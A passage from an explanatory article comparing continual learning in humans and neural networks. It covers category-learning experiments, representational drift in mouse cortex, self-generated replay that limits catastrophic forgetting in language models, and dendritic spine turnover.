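| Winter accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy for memorised summer positions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The lumpers were better than the splitters at applying the rule to new cases but worse at remembering individual plants. They were also worse at recalling whether a plant had come from task A or task B (75.5% correct against 90.2% for splitters), so they weren't simply paying more attention.

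The match is only in behaviour. The researchers did not record brain activity, and nothing in a brain is known to correspond to the size of a network's initial weights. The experiment took about 35 minutes, too short for sleep to play a part. People may forget less when they have a night to consolidate each task.

Another experiment found a clearer difference between people and ordinary networks. Participants judged pictures of trees by their leaves in one garden and by their branches in another. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reports that people who practised one garden at a time did better in a later mixed test than people who practised both together. Training an ordinary network on one task at a time causes catastrophic forgetting.

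### Stable behaviour with changing neurons

A brain's representations can change even when the animal is no longer learning a task. Laura Driscoll and colleagues followed several hundred neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for a month while the mice ran through a virtual maze they already knew well. The activity was mostly stable within a day. But over weeks, many neurons changed which part of the maze they responded to, according to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*. A decoder trained on one day's activity, much like a probe for a language model, did worse on days further from the training day. Neuroscientists call this *representational drift* and have also found it in the hippocampus and in areas for vision and smell.

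Drift can leave information intact. Suppose one neuron fires before left turns and another before right turns, and a month later they have swapped roles. The pair still distinguishes left from right perfectly, but a decoder trained in the first week would get every turn wrong. The rest of the brain must either adjust to such changes or rely on some pattern that stays the same.

The cause of drift is still disputed. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) found that drift was about equally strong throughout a maze, not concentrated where the mice's behaviour had changed most, which is evidence against subtle changes in behaviour as the cause. In some theories, drift results from continual learning elsewhere in the same circuits, but *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) argues that it can occur even if no synapses change. *Memory engram stability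 and flexibility* (2024) lists several views of its role, including that it helps the brain keep learning, that it marks when memories formed, and that it is a fault the brain has to compensate for.

Drift makes it harder to explain how memories last by persistent synapses alone. The best evidence for persistent spines comes from studies of motor skills, while much of the evidence for drift comes from studies of navigation and perception, so different kinds of memory may be stable in different ways.

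### How much depends on the training data

Comparisons between brains and networks usually put the network at a disadvantage. In a typical forgetting experiment, the old data disappears as soon as the new task begins. A brain can replay old experiences by itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave language models a similar ability by having them write their own replay data before learning something new. The training loss was

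loss on new data + λ × KL(old, new) on the replayed text

so the model had to keep its old predictions on that text while it learned the new material.

A small transformer learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Its accuracy on each old task collapsed with ordinary training, but it forgot nothing when training included examples of the old tasks that it had written itself. The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama chat model with 1 billion parameters on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay data, they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data. The KL penalty on these passages prevented almost all the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused on tests of science and general knowledge.

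Replay has a limit, because a model needs spare capacity to store new information without losing the old. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, then taught it Spanish. Even with replay, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English.

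Catastrophic forgetting is largely a result of training on new data alone, so it isn't inevitable in networks. The better-established difference is that brains have separate systems for fast and slow learning and replay memories on their own, while a standard language model does neither. People also seem able to benefit from learning one task at a time, while ordinary networks learn badly that way. But similar tasks can interfere with each other in both people and networks.

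The comparison is much weaker for loss of plasticity. These experiments show that networks can lose plasticity and that small changes to training can often prevent it, but none of them tests whether people lose it over thousands of tasks. Brains do keep replacing connections. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* reports that when mice learned to reach for food, about half of their new dendritic spines lasted eight days, and that with longer training the mice also lost more of their old spines. This turnover resembles the resets in continual backpropagation, but it is unknown whether it is what keeps brains able to learn.
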